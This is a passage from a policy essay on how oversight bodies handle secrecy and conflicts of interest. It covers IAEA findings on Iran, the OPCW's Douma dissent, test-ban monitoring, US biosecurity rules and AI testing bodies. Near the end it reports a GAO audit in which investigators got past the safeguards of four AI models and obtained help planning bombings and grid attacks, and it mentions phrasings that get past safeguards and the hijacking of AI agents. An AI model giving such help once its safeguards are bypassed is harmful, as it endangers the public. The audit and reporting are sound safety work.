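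The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that in November 2024 the Board asked for a comprehensive assessment by spring 2025. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head since 2019, delivered it on 31 May. He concluded that the sites had belonged to an undeclared nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s. In his *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that June, Grossi said Iran had repeatedly failed to answer questions about the particles or had given answers that were not technically credible. He also said Iran had cleaned up the sites, which made them harder to investigate, and had accumulated more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

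Iran's diplomats replied on 3 June in the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General* (2025). They argued that the IAEA should use only verified sources, and that its main conclusions came "entirely" from baseless Israeli claims. "Entirely" is an exaggeration, because the inspectors collected the particles themselves. Iran did not deny that the particles existed, but blamed sabotage for them.

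Some of the Iranian objections are stronger. The diplomats complained that the report made several allegations that the IAEA had never raised with Iran, including one about devices for starting a nuclear explosion. They also said the IAEA had supported its claim that containers were moved from one site to another with a single poor satellite picture. Iran has reasons to discredit the report, but outsiders can't settle these points because the IAEA does not publish the intelligence it receives. The agency could at least state which conclusions rest on its own measurements and which would lose their support if a government's documents were forged.

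The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) found the evidence serious enough to refer to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* favoured diplomacy but rejected Iran's argument that the IAEA was reopening an investigation, closed in 2015, into weapons work. The IAEA still had a duty to find out what had happened to undeclared uranium, however old it was.

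On 12 June 2025 the Board voted that Iran was not complying with its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. During the war Grossi told CNN that the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to make a nuclear weapon, Rudaw reported. Dawn quoted Esmaeil Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, as replying, "This is too late." Baghaei accused Grossi of hiding this truth in a biased report that Iran's enemies had used as a pretext for war.

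Grossi had openly dated the secret programme to the early 2000s and had claimed only that he could not guarantee Iran's present activities were peaceful. His report came out a fortnight before the attack because of a deadline the Board had set. But when inspectors say they cannot rule something out, others can easily quote them as saying it is happening. Inspectors who know that a war may be close have good reason to state what they have not found near the top of their reports.

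### Inspectors' access to Iran since the war

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA by law at the beginning of July 2025, and the last inspectors left two days later, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran officially suspends cooperation with IAEA* and The Algemeiner's *IAEA pulls inspectors from Iran as standoff over access drags on* (2025). Naharnet's *Iran formally suspends cooperation with UN nuclear watchdog* reported that the ultra-conservative newspaper *Kayhan* had claimed that IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi was an Israeli spy who deserved execution, though the government said it was not threatening him.

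By November 2025 inspectors were back at many of Iran's undamaged sites. Then another war started on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were attacked again. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). Iran still did not let inspectors into the bombed sites.

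The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia and China, which can veto any action by the Council, voted against. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* gives the IAEA's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60% before the first attacks. That would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA believes that over 200 kilograms are at one site, but it does not know how much survived.

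In November Grossi reported that he could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons, and suggested that it restore inspectors' access in small steps (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*). He told the Board that inspectors had visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr in the previous quarter (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the IAEA could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, 2026, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*).

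Iran also says the United States could use inspectors' findings to choose new targets. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an openly partisan article from the Iranian news agency ABNA, makes this argument but offers no evidence that inspectors have passed on secrets. The argument is convenient for a government that may have uranium to hide, but a country whose declared sites have been attacked twice has reason to worry about telling anyone where it moved the contents, especially after UNSCOM. Grossi can forbid his staff to share their notes, but he has to report their findings to the Board, which includes the United States.

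### Douma and the OPCW's dissenting inspectors

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, enforces the treaty that bans chemical weapons. Its hardest recent dispute was among its own scientists, over events in Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. Dozens of people died there on 7 April 2018, during Syria's civil war. The United States, Britain and France blamed a chemical attack by the Syrian government and fired missiles at Syria a week later, before OPCW inspectors had reached the town.

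An OPCW fact-finding mission examined two yellow gas cylinders, one on a roof terrace and one on a bed beneath a hole in the ceiling. In its final report, on 1 March 2019, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, had been used as a weapon. Its mandate did not allow it to identify the attacker. But only the government's side had aircraft, so evidence that the cylinders had been dropped from the air would implicate that side.

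In May 2019 a group of British academics who doubted the official account published a leaked engineering assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector who had worked in Douma. He thought it more likely that someone had placed both cylinders by hand, which would mean the scene was staged. The mission had not mentioned his assessment. Al-Bab's *OPCW chief speaks about Douma leaked document* (2019) records the charge that the OPCW had suppressed it for political reasons, and the response from the organisation's head, Fernando Arias. He said he had set the assessment aside for a new team with the power to determine who was responsible, because it bore on that question. The mission had relied on three outside experts for the engineering, and they found that the damage fitted cylinders falling from above.

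The explanation is only partly convincing. If the mission's mandate allowed it to publish analysis suggesting that the cylinders fell, it is hard to see why the mandate would exclude analysis suggesting that they did not.

A second inspector complained that managers had removed important doubts from a draft of the mission's interim report. The Courage Foundation, which supports whistleblowers, convened a panel that heard from one of the dissenters. The panel claimed in *Analytical Points* (2019) that many of the inspectors who went to Syria had no part in the final report and did not see it until it was public. The panel included José Bustani, the OPCW's first head, whom member states dismissed in 2002 at the urging of the United States. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. In a statement in a United Nations (2020) document, Henderson called the final report a "complete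 turnaround" from what the team had understood in 2018, and asked for science and engineering to settle the matter.

The OPCW investigated the leaks instead. Its deputy head, Odette Melono, explained in her *Opening Remarks* (2020) that she had led the inquiry with two external investigators, although an OPCW statement described it as the work of outsiders. The investigators interviewed 29 witnesses, but the two dissenters declined to take part. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) played down both men's roles, saying that Henderson was never a member of the mission and that the other inspector left the organisation before most of the analysis was done. Arias added that they "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence".

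Critics replied, for instance in *OPCW Tries to Discredit Whistleblowers in Response to Douma Leaks* (2020), that the inquiry had avoided the substance of the complaints. They were right about this, since finding out who broke the confidentiality rules cannot show whether an engineering calculation is correct. But the OPCW had reasons to care about secrecy. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* recounts that Russian agents tried to hack the organisation's wifi and that Russia paraded alleged witnesses from Douma at a news conference. Witnesses will stop talking to inspectors if they expect such treatment.

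The new team published its findings on 27 January 2023, after two years of work. It found reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the two cylinders, killing 43 identified people. It had considered 70 samples and 66 witness statements, and commissioned simulations of how the cylinders fell and how the gas spread. It also investigated the Syrian government's suggestion that rebels had staged the scene, but found no concrete evidence for it. Western governments said the report settled the matter, while Syria and Russia rejected it. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, medics who had earlier denied that a chemical attack took place said officials had pressured them to deny it.

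The OPCW was therefore probably right about Douma and Henderson was probably wrong, but the OPCW still handled him badly. In the American weapons laboratories, a director who disagrees with a red team must still report its findings, and a similar rule would have helped the OPCW. If it had published Henderson's calculations in March 2019 alongside those of the three outside experts, engineers anywhere could have compared them. Instead, his assessment first appeared as a leak, which made it look stronger than it was.

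### The test-ban organisation and its shared data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. The treaty's organisation in Vienna avoids many of these disputes because it gathers its own evidence and gives all member states the same data. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations around the world, most of which are working. Seismic stations record tremors, underwater microphones record sound in the oceans, and other instruments detect very low-pitched sound or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Sixteen laboratories analyse the samples.

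A data centre in Vienna combines the measurements and calculates when and where each event happened. It then screens out those that were clearly natural. In most earthquakes, blocks of rock slide past one another, which produces strong waves along the Earth's surface. An underground explosion pushes the rock outwards in all directions, so its surface waves are weak compared with the waves that travel through the Earth's interior. The centre tells member states which events appear natural, but under the treaty the states, not the centre, judge whether any of the others was a nuclear test.

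By the time North Korea announced a nuclear test in February 2013, 94 seismic stations had recorded it. About eight weeks later, a station in Japan detected two forms of radioactive xenon in proportions that fitted an explosion on that date. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization reported that the gas was consistent with the test, and governments drew their own conclusions.

Outside scientists can also use shared data to correct an intelligence agency. In August 1997 American officials suspected that a tremor was a Russian nuclear test on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. University seismologists compared recordings from several countries and showed that it came from under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site, and looked like an earthquake. By November the CIA had accepted that it was not a nuclear explosion. The seismologists needed no security clearance,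 and Russia did not have to trust an American agency's account of the evidence.

The organisation's staff don't have to accuse anyone, so governments have less reason to put pressure on them. But a government that dislikes the evidence can refuse to draw the obvious conclusion, and small countries may not have seismologists who can argue with that government. The treaty has never come into force, because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it. Until it does, the organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspicious site. Even then, 30 of the 51 countries on its executive council would have to approve each inspection, and their debate would be partly about intelligence.

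The system depends on a physical effect that few other weapons produce. A nuclear explosion of any significant size shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, and the country responsible can't prevent it. A distant station can't detect a store of nerve agent or a hidden container of uranium, so the IAEA and the OPCW have to inspect sites in person, and they will continue to need others to tell them where to look.

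## Biosecurity: the science advisory board and the bird flu papers

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on biological research that could help people cause disease as well as prevent it. Its hardest case began in 2011, when scientists made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The board first advised withholding some details. About three months later it voted in favor of publication, after officials failed to find a workable way to give the details only to people who needed them. The government has rewritten its rules for such research several times since, and in 2026 it banned federal funding for the most dangerous kind.

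### The Fink report

Letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in the autumn of 2001. The following spring, a National Academies committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink began to consider how to stop terrorists from exploiting biology without holding back the science. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, published in 2004 and known as the Fink report, found that under the existing rules nobody had the job of deciding, before an experiment took place, whether the danger of misuse outweighed the benefits.

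The committee wanted someone to review any experiment that would:

1. make a vaccine ineffective;
2. make a microbe resistant to useful drugs;
3. make a microbe more harmful, or a harmless one harmful;
4. help a microbe spread more easily;
5. change which species it can infect;
6. help it escape detection;
7. help someone turn a microbe or toxin into a weapon.

A committee at the scientist's own institution would review the work first. About 400 institutions already had such committees to check genetic engineering. Difficult cases would go to a national committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. Fink's committee wanted these reviews done early because scientists talk about their results at conferences long before they send a paper to a journal.

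It left publication to the voluntary judgement of scientists and editors. Like President Reagan's directive NSDD-189, it held that the government should restrict basic research only by classifying it. It opposed a new category of "sensitive but unclassified" biology because vague labels might deter scientists from researching defences against bioterrorism. At the time, it considered losing those scientists a greater risk than accidentally publishing something dangerous.

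The committee also proposed a national board where scientists and security officials could talk. It considered making the board independent but preferred to put it in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, which already led the relevant research. It acknowledged that "no solution meets all the criteria". The choice kept the board close to the experts but also meant it would advise the department that paid for many of the experiments.

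### A board that could only advise

The health secretary chartered the board in March 2004. Shea (2007), in *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*, describes a board of up to 25 voting members, whom the secretary chose from fields such as biology, law and security. None could be a federal employee. Non-voting officials represented the intelligence agencies and the departments that funded biological research. A White House adviser told the members that every cabinet secretary would listen to them, but the board had no power to stop an experiment or a paper.

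The board also depended on others for its work. By 2012 the NSABB listed advising on the conduct and communication of dual-use research among its duties, but only "as requested". Under the charter reproduced on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, an NIH employee calls or approves every meeting and approves the agenda.

The board's first test came in 2005, when *Science* was about to publish a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus and the health secretary asked the board for advice. The board unanimously supported publication and suggested an accompanying editorial on the security questions. The editor of *Science*, Donald Kennedy, complained of an "11th-hour intervention" and wrote that he would have published the paper whatever the board said, unless the government classified it. The same year, another journal published a paper on how terrorists might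 poison the milk supply, despite objections from HHS. The government had not funded that research, so it could not threaten to withdraw a grant.

### The ferret experiments

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, although mild cases may have been missed. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry. Scientists did not know whether it could spread easily among people, and NIH paid several groups to find out which genetic changes would allow this.

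The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* describes what two of the groups found in ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in Wisconsin combined part of H5N1 with the virus that caused the 2009 pandemic. The hybrid spread between ferrets in separate cages but did not kill them, and existing vaccines and drugs worked against it. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam altered H5N1 itself, and the altered virus also spread between cages.

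Supporters thought the results could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in poultry before it caused a pandemic. The changes Fouchier's group identified had already appeared separately in wild viruses, so they might one day appear together. Sceptics replied that surveillance was too poor for such a warning to help, and that looking for these changes might distract people from others. They also feared that a modified virus could escape from a laboratory or that someone could use the papers to make one. As the Congressional Research Service points out, there was no accepted way to calculate how likely these outcomes were, so experts could reach opposite conclusions without either side making an obvious mistake.

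### Why nobody could share the details selectively

Kawaoka sent his paper to *Nature* and Fouchier sent his to *Science*. The board reviewed both in the autumn of 2011. In December, HHS announced that the board had advised the journals to report that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, which was what health officials most needed to know, but to leave out the details that would help someone repeat the work. Scientists and officials with a good reason to see those details would get them separately. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

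The compromise depended on a way to share the details, but none existed. Classifying the papers would have kept the details from many of the foreign health officials who were supposed to use them, and American secrecy law could not easily control a manuscript in Rotterdam.

Sharing the details without classifying them raised other problems. American export law exempts basic research that scientists publish openly, so a scientist could have needed a licence to send the withheld part of a paper to a colleague abroad. Copies in government files might also have been open to freedom-of-information requests. And someone would have had to decide which laboratories and health ministries around the world could be trusted with the details.

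The countries most at risk had their own reasons to object. Indonesia, where H5N1 had killed many people, stopped sharing virus samples for a time in 2007, complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines it could not afford. If the US government decided who could read research on the virus, such countries might share less. Fouchier had also already described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, the sort of early disclosure that Fink's committee had warned about.

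In February 2012 the WHO brought flu experts and health officials together in Geneva. Fouchier and Kawaoka presented unpublished data and clarified their findings. The participants concluded that publishing the full papers after a delay would benefit public health more than publishing parts of them quickly.

### The votes of March 2012

HHS reconvened the board in a closed meeting on 29 and 30 March. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members read revised versions of both papers, questioned the scientists, and received a classified security briefing and unpublished information on how the virus was behaving in nature. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections.

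The board split over Fouchier's paper partly because members disagreed about how dangerous his altered virus was. The majority thought his mutations did not produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The minority thought the virus appeared to be as dangerous as the H5N1 it came from, and that the paper would directly help someone misuse it. They also doubted that surveillance teams could make much use of the mutations soon. They were less worried about Kawaoka's paper because he had worked with milder strains.

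Even the majority attached the condition that the paper not include any further information that would help someone make a virus with both properties. All the members agreed that the government urgently needed a secure way to share sensitive results with people who had a legitimate need for them.

Since December, the scientists had revised their papers and supplied new data, board members had received a classified briefing, and the plan to share the details selectively had failed. In its findings, the board also expressed concern that other countries might cooperate less if the United States appeared to be withholding useful health information. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these factors mattered, and the classified briefing is the hardest to assess. It could have contained good evidence that terrorists were not interested in the work, or very little evidence at all.

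### The complaint that NIH had steered the meeting

By early April the board and the WHO supported full publication, as MDedge's *Controversy over H5N1 flu continues* noted. Then a letter leaked from Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, who ran an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. Writing to Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for science policy, he argued that the agenda and choice of speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred", according to Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*.

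Patterson denied the charge. She replied that Osterholm had misunderstood some of the facts and had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, according to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). CIDRAP is Osterholm's own centre, but 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity boards decision on bird flu studies* (2012) also covered her denial.

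Nobody has shown that NIH set out to fix the result. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* records that six members still voted against Fouchier's paper and that Osterholm himself voted to publish Kawaoka's. But NIH had funded the experiments, and its staff chose the speakers for the meeting where the board would decide whether the results were too dangerous to publish. Patterson's point about the draft agenda is a fair criticism of Osterholm, but it doesn't remove that conflict of interest. The board could have avoided much of the suspicion by letting its own members choose some of the speakers, including at least one expert who opposed publication.

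In July 2014 NIH told the board's 11 remaining original members, including Osterholm, that their service was over. NIH described this as ordinary turnover, and most had served well beyond their original terms. But people who had questioned NIH's handling of the case left just before the board took up the wider question of whether the government should fund such experiments.

### The Dutch export licence

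Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government. European export rules cover technical information about dangerous microbes as well as the microbes, and Dutch officials decided that sending the paper to *Science* would be an export. Fouchier argued that the exemption for basic research applied, and at first said he would publish without a licence. He eventually applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in late April 2012. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

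Fouchier's employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to establish that he had not needed a licence. A Dutch court ruled for the government in 2013. In 2015 an appeals court set that ruling aside without deciding whether he had needed a licence, because he had received one and the medical centre no longer had enough at stake.

The Dutch government therefore claimed a legal power that the American board never had. If the claim was right, an official could have blocked a paper that the board and the WHO both wanted published. The officials who issue export licences specialise in trade controls, and in this case they had to judge within weeks a question that had divided a board of experts. A licence could let a government share sensitive details selectively by naming the people allowed to receive them, but it is awkward for information that scientists in dozens of countries may need.

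### From the 2014 funding pause to the 2024 policy

Just before the board's March 2012 meeting, the government released a policy requiring funding agencies to check ongoing research for dangerous uses. It covered the types of experiments on Fink's list, but only when they involved one of 15 microbes and toxins. A companion policy in 2014 also gave universities duties.

In the summer of 2014 federal laboratories had several accidents. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox turned up on the NIH campus. In October the White House paused new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It asked scientists already funded for this work to stop voluntarily, and the board began studying how to assess the risks.

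The pause lasted until December 2017, when HHS adopted a new review framework. NIH staff referred any proposal that they could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that might cause a pandemic. A group of officials from across HHS then weighed the risks and benefits and advised the funding agency, which made the decision. HHS did not publish the group's membership or its detailed reasoning. In early 2019 a journalist revealed that the group had cleared further work by Kawaoka and Fouchier.

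The Biden administration combined the separate policies into one in May 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, the new policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, and institutions had already prepared for it. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The order also suspended federal funding for research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", work that gives a biological agent dangerous new properties.

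The science office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist and critic of such research who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that the delay had no practical reason. The new policy came out on 28 July 2026, almost 11 months late.

### The ban of July 2026

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, which closely resemble those on Fink's list but add recreating an extinct microbe. Fink's committee wanted such experiments reviewed, but the new policy bans federal funding for them if they could also have serious consequences for society. Wain-Hobson, a longtime critic of this research, welcomed the ban in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) and took it to cover experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

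The policy also drops the old list of microbes. As Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains, officials now consider the possible consequences of the work instead. This closes an obvious loophole, because a dangerous experiment could involve a microbe that nobody had thought to list, but it also makes the rules harder to apply:

| Category | Test | Result |
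|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | The work seeks or achieves a listed outcome, or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one | No federal funding |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | Experts would expect a listed outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood" | Funding possible after outside review |

A scientist therefore has to distinguish a substantial risk from a non-trivial one, and the policy gives no figure for either. Scientists must state in writing which category their work belongs to. If they fail to recognise and report that it has become dangerous, they can lose their grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) summarises a news report in which even some supporters of tighter regulation worried that the vague wording would confuse people.

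The policy is also unclear about whether benefits count. It begins by ruling out some research "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition calls for weighing possible benefits for vaccines and drugs against the harm. Officials could therefore cite the policy in support of opposite decisions.

A single government-wide body reviews the uncertain cases. Its members include officials as well as experts in subjects from virology to law enforcement. The body must publish their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. Intelligence and defence agencies can give it information. It should normally finish a review within 90 days, or 30 for urgent national security work. It can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work is not dangerous. This is an improvement on 2011, when the board first saw the ferret experiments after the scientists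 had finished them.

The U.S. Government calls this body an "independent third-party" reviewer, but that overstates its independence. The agencies that fund the research set it up, and they decide whether to fund the work after receiving its recommendation. The White House has the final say over how every agency implements the policy. The review body must report publicly on its recommendations each year, though it can leave out information that would endanger national security or reveal business secrets.

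Publication remains mostly up to the journals, and the policy only invites them to consider stricter checks. An agency can require a scientist to control sensitive information as a condition of a grant, so they can now argue about restrictions before there are any results to suppress. The policy still does not create the secure channel for sharing sensitive findings that all the board's members wanted in 2012.

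The policy set a deadline of about mid-October 2026 to establish the review body and about mid-January 2027 for agencies' detailed rules. The suspension that Trump ordered in May 2025 continues until both are in place, so research that may turn out to be acceptable could be on hold for 20 months.

The old board has no role in the new system. NIH's page lists five voting members, although the charter allows 25, and the last meeting listed there was in November 2024. The board's last listed assignment was to study how AI models and other software might help someone design a pathogen, and how to test for that ability. The 2026 policy does not restrict purely computational research unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. A group of officials will monitor the subject instead.

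### What the reviews caught and what they delayed

There is little evidence on whether any of these reviews made people safer. Nobody is known to have used the ferret papers to make a weapon, but such a disaster was unlikely even without the rules, so 14 years without one is weak evidence that the rules helped. The HHS group created in 2017 reviewed only three projects in its first few years, too few to show how often it would catch a dangerous one.

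The small number may indicate a problem with referrals, because the group saw only the proposals NIH sent it. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised HHS for never defining what officials could "reasonably" expect an experiment to produce. Two careful officials could therefore disagree about whether to refer the same proposal.

One known failure involved EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that used NIH money to support coronavirus research in Wuhan. NIH had told it to report at once if its modified viruses grew much faster than the originals. In 2021 NIH informed Congress that mice infected with one modified virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. NIH also said that the viruses in those experiments could not have become the one that causes Covid-19 because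 they were too different from it. The episode is still good evidence that a review can fail if it relies on scientists to report their own unexpected results. The 2026 policy also relies on self-reporting, but it adds audits and heavier penalties.

The drawbacks are somewhat easier to see. The 2014 pause stopped projects that were trying to give mice a form of MERS so that scientists could test drugs and vaccines on them. NIH exempted some of this work within about two months, which suggests the order was too broad. The ferret papers appeared about six months after the board's first advice. That delay probably did little harm, since no H5N1 pandemic was under way and the researchers used the time to correct and clarify their work.

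### The case for an independent biosafety agency

For most of this period NIH funded the experiments, ran the board's meetings and decided which proposals needed closer review. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict between promoting reactors and judging their safety, until Congress gave the safety role to a separate regulator. Some critics of pathogen research want a separate regulator for biology too.

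In 2024 Senator Rand Paul introduced the Risky Research Review Act, which would create a nine-member board outside the funding agencies. The board would have five life scientists, two national security experts, a biosafety expert and an executive director. No federal agency could fund high-risk biological research without its approval, whereas the NSABB could only advise. Some biosafety specialists have proposed a larger National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency, which would combine rules now spread across several departments and also cover private laboratories.

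One objection is that such a body would struggle to find reviewers. Most people who understand flu viruses well enough to judge a difficult experiment also study them, and many depend on NIH grants. Without these researchers the body may misjudge the science, but including them brings back part of the conflict of interest. It could manage this problem by using scientists from related fields and paying specialists to give evidence without a vote.

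Delay is another concern. Universities already answer to their own committees, the funding agency and the programme that licenses work with the most dangerous microbes. An agency that added another review would slow research, including work on vaccines, particularly if its definition of high-risk work were as vague as the one in the 2026 policy. The risk of delay is a better argument for merging the existing reviews than for leaving them with the funders.

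Legal independence also protects reviewers less than it once seemed to. In 2025, Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, showing how quickly a president can remove someone Congress meant to protect. A biosafety agency would be vulnerable to opposing pressures, since one president might want to ban most pathogen research and the next might want a vaccine quickly.

Its main advantage would be legal reach. The White House can attach conditions to federal money, but a company that takes none can largely ignore them. The U.S. Government acknowledges in its 2026 policy that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American organisations would require a new law. Even that law would not have given American officials control over a privately funded laboratory in Rotterdam.

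## The conflicts compared across the cases

The answers to the four questions differ widely between the cases:

| Case | Who sets the standard | Who judges | Who may publish | Who can overrule or dismiss | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | CAISSI, for its own tests | CAISSI | CAISSI, unless the White House objects | Commerce Secretary and, in practice, the White House | Officials halted most assessments in June 2026 |
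| NSA hacking tests (US) | NSA director | NSA director, as critics read the order | The agencies, "as appropriate" | The president | No public threshold or results |
| AISI (UK) | AISI for tests, each developer for acceptable risk | AISI, if the developer gives access | AISI, within limits of secrecy and tact | Ministers; the White House can interrupt access | Public warnings, but 17 days without new American models |
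| NIST and the NSA (Dual EC) | NIST formally, with an algorithm from the NSA | NIST, relying on the NSA's advice | NIST and any outside cryptographer | NIST could refuse but deferred | A probable back door stayed in the standard until 2014 |
| Atomic Energy Commission | The commissioners | The commissioners | The commissioners | The president and Congress; the AEC controlled clearances | It hid an accident study, and Congress abolished it |
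| Nuclear weapons laboratories | The laboratories and NNSA | Directors, red teams, the rival laboratory and JASON | NNSA, though directors' letters reach Congress unchanged | The president; sponsors can drop JASON | Reviewers found that plutonium ages slowly, and NNSA at first blacked this out |
| IAEA | Treaties and the Board | Inspectors, then the Board | The director general, through reports to the Board | The Board; a state can shut inspectors out | It exposed forged documents but lost access in Iran |
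| OPCW (Douma) | The treaty and the mission's mandate | The mission, with three outside experts | The OPCW's managers | The managers | Probably the right finding, but a dissent leaked |
| US biosecurity board | The health department | The board advises and funders decide | Authors and journals | The health secretary chooses members | Both bird flu papers appeared after about six months |

In four of these cases the public learned something important only through a leak or a freedom-of-information request: the AEC's accident study, the NSA's memos about Dual EC, JASON's summary on plutonium and Ian Henderson's assessment of the Douma cylinders. Findings that never became public can't appear in the table, so the table probably understates how often concealment succeeds. The cases are also few, and people remember some of them because something went wrong, so they are better evidence of how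 a conflict works than of how often it happens.

### Secrecy against checking

Secrecy did the least harm where outsiders could still examine the result of the secret work. IBM and the NSA wouldn't fully explain the tables in the Data Encryption Standard, but the tables were public, and cryptographers eventually found that they were sound. The AEC denied that its accident study existed, so critics couldn't examine it.

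A recent audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) shows how much a body can publish while protecting a dangerous method. In spring 2026, GAO investigators secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, and got past each platform's safeguards in less than 12 hours. They obtained information that could help someone set off a bomb or attack the electrical grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO withheld the prompts and did not say which platform gave which answers. GAO did publish what kind of help the models gave and how long this took. It also agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance.

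The White House has been far more secretive about its framework for testing frontier models. Neither the government nor the companies have to release results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued four agencies for the unclassified materials, such as the terms of participation and the rules on who gets access to the models. A White House spokesperson replied that the materials being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

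### Using a weakness or warning people about it

An agency that breaks into foreign networks loses a possible way in whenever somebody fixes a flaw in the software those networks run. It therefore has a reason not to disclose the flaws it knows about, and it may be the only one that knows about them.

The NSA would not discuss unexplained numbers in two public standards, the Data Encryption Standard and Dual EC. The secrecy hid a strength in the first and very probably a back door in the second. For years outsiders saw much the same thing in both cases, so the NSA's good conduct over the first standard was little help in judging the second.

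AI models can find flaws in other people's software, but they also have flaws, such as phrasings that get past their safeguards. A foreign ministry that relied on an American AI agent would be an attractive target for anyone who knew how to hijack the agent. Executive Order 14409 set up a clearinghouse to coordinate software patches, but its text in the Federal Register sets no deadline for telling a software maker about a flaw and doesn't require anyone to tell an AI developer about a weakness in its model.

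A top NSA official says the agency wants access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026). Someone who has no use for the flaws the agency finds in those models should have a say in whether to disclose them.

Exploiting a civilian institution can also damage the institution, as American eavesdropping damaged the UN inspectors in Iraq.

### Promotion and national advantage against safety

When the same body promoted a technology and judged its safety, its scientists often reported their results honestly. Brookhaven's scientists told the AEC how bad a reactor accident could be, and CAISI's figures on Chinese models look sound. The conflict of interest mostly affected which questions officials asked and which answers they released. The AEC let spending on the safety of ordinary reactors fall while it favoured the breeder reactor. NIH staff chose the speakers for a meeting about experiments that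 NIH had funded. The only model CAISI is known to have assessed during the halt was Chinese.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed checklist for reporting AI tests, is meant to expose this kind of bias by covering tests that would otherwise go unreported. Testers would state whether they had also run an evaluation on earlier versions of the model, who received the results at each stage, and how they were addressing the risk of selective reporting.

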